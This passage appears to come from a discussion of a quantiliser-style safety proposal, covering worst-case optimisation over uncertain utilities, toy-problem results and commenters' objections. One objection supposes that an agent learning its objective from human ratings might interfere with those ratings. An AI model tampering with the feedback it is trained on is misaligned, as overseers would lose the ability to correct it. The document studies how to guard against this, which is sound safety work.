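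The full proposal replaces the single proxy value with a probability distribution over the possible utilities of each policy, and limits how improbable the true utilities are on average under that distribution. It then picks the distribution over policies that does best in the worst case, considering every utility function within that limit. In a toy problem with 40 policies, q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information improved. The result is often an ordinary quantiliser, but it sometimes drops the highest-ranked policies because their estimates are too uncertain.

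The guarantee depends on how accurate the bound is. If the designer believes that k is 0.0002 when it is really 0.02, the formula gives q = 0.02 and a guarantee of at least 0.98, but the true guarantee is below zero. The bound also covers only situations that resemble the test cases, and people can label only outcomes they can evaluate. According to the proposal, the bound gives almost no protection in situations that never occur under the reference distribution.

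One commenter also objected that almost any regulariser, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the question is which worst case matches what we want. The reply was that people can understand this worst case and measure its size. That seems a fair defence, since a designer can test a proxy's average error but has no similar test for an adversary's budget.

Another commenter doubted that the method extends to long plans. The proposal would choose each action conditional on the earlier ones, so that the whole plan follows the intended distribution, but this requires an exact breakdown of that distribution into steps, which is rarely available. The same commenter worried that an agent that keeps learning its objective from human ratings might come to interfere with them. The proposal avoids this by fixing the distribution over utilities before deployment, but then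 the agent can't correct a mistake in that distribution after deployment.

A third commenter expected designers to be tempted to optimise a little harder than the bound allows. In the simplified example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average proxy value from 0.90 to 0.95 but reduces the guaranteed true value from 0.80 to 0.75. The designer sees the higher proxy value immediately, but notices the lost protection only if the proxy turns out to be wrong where it matters.
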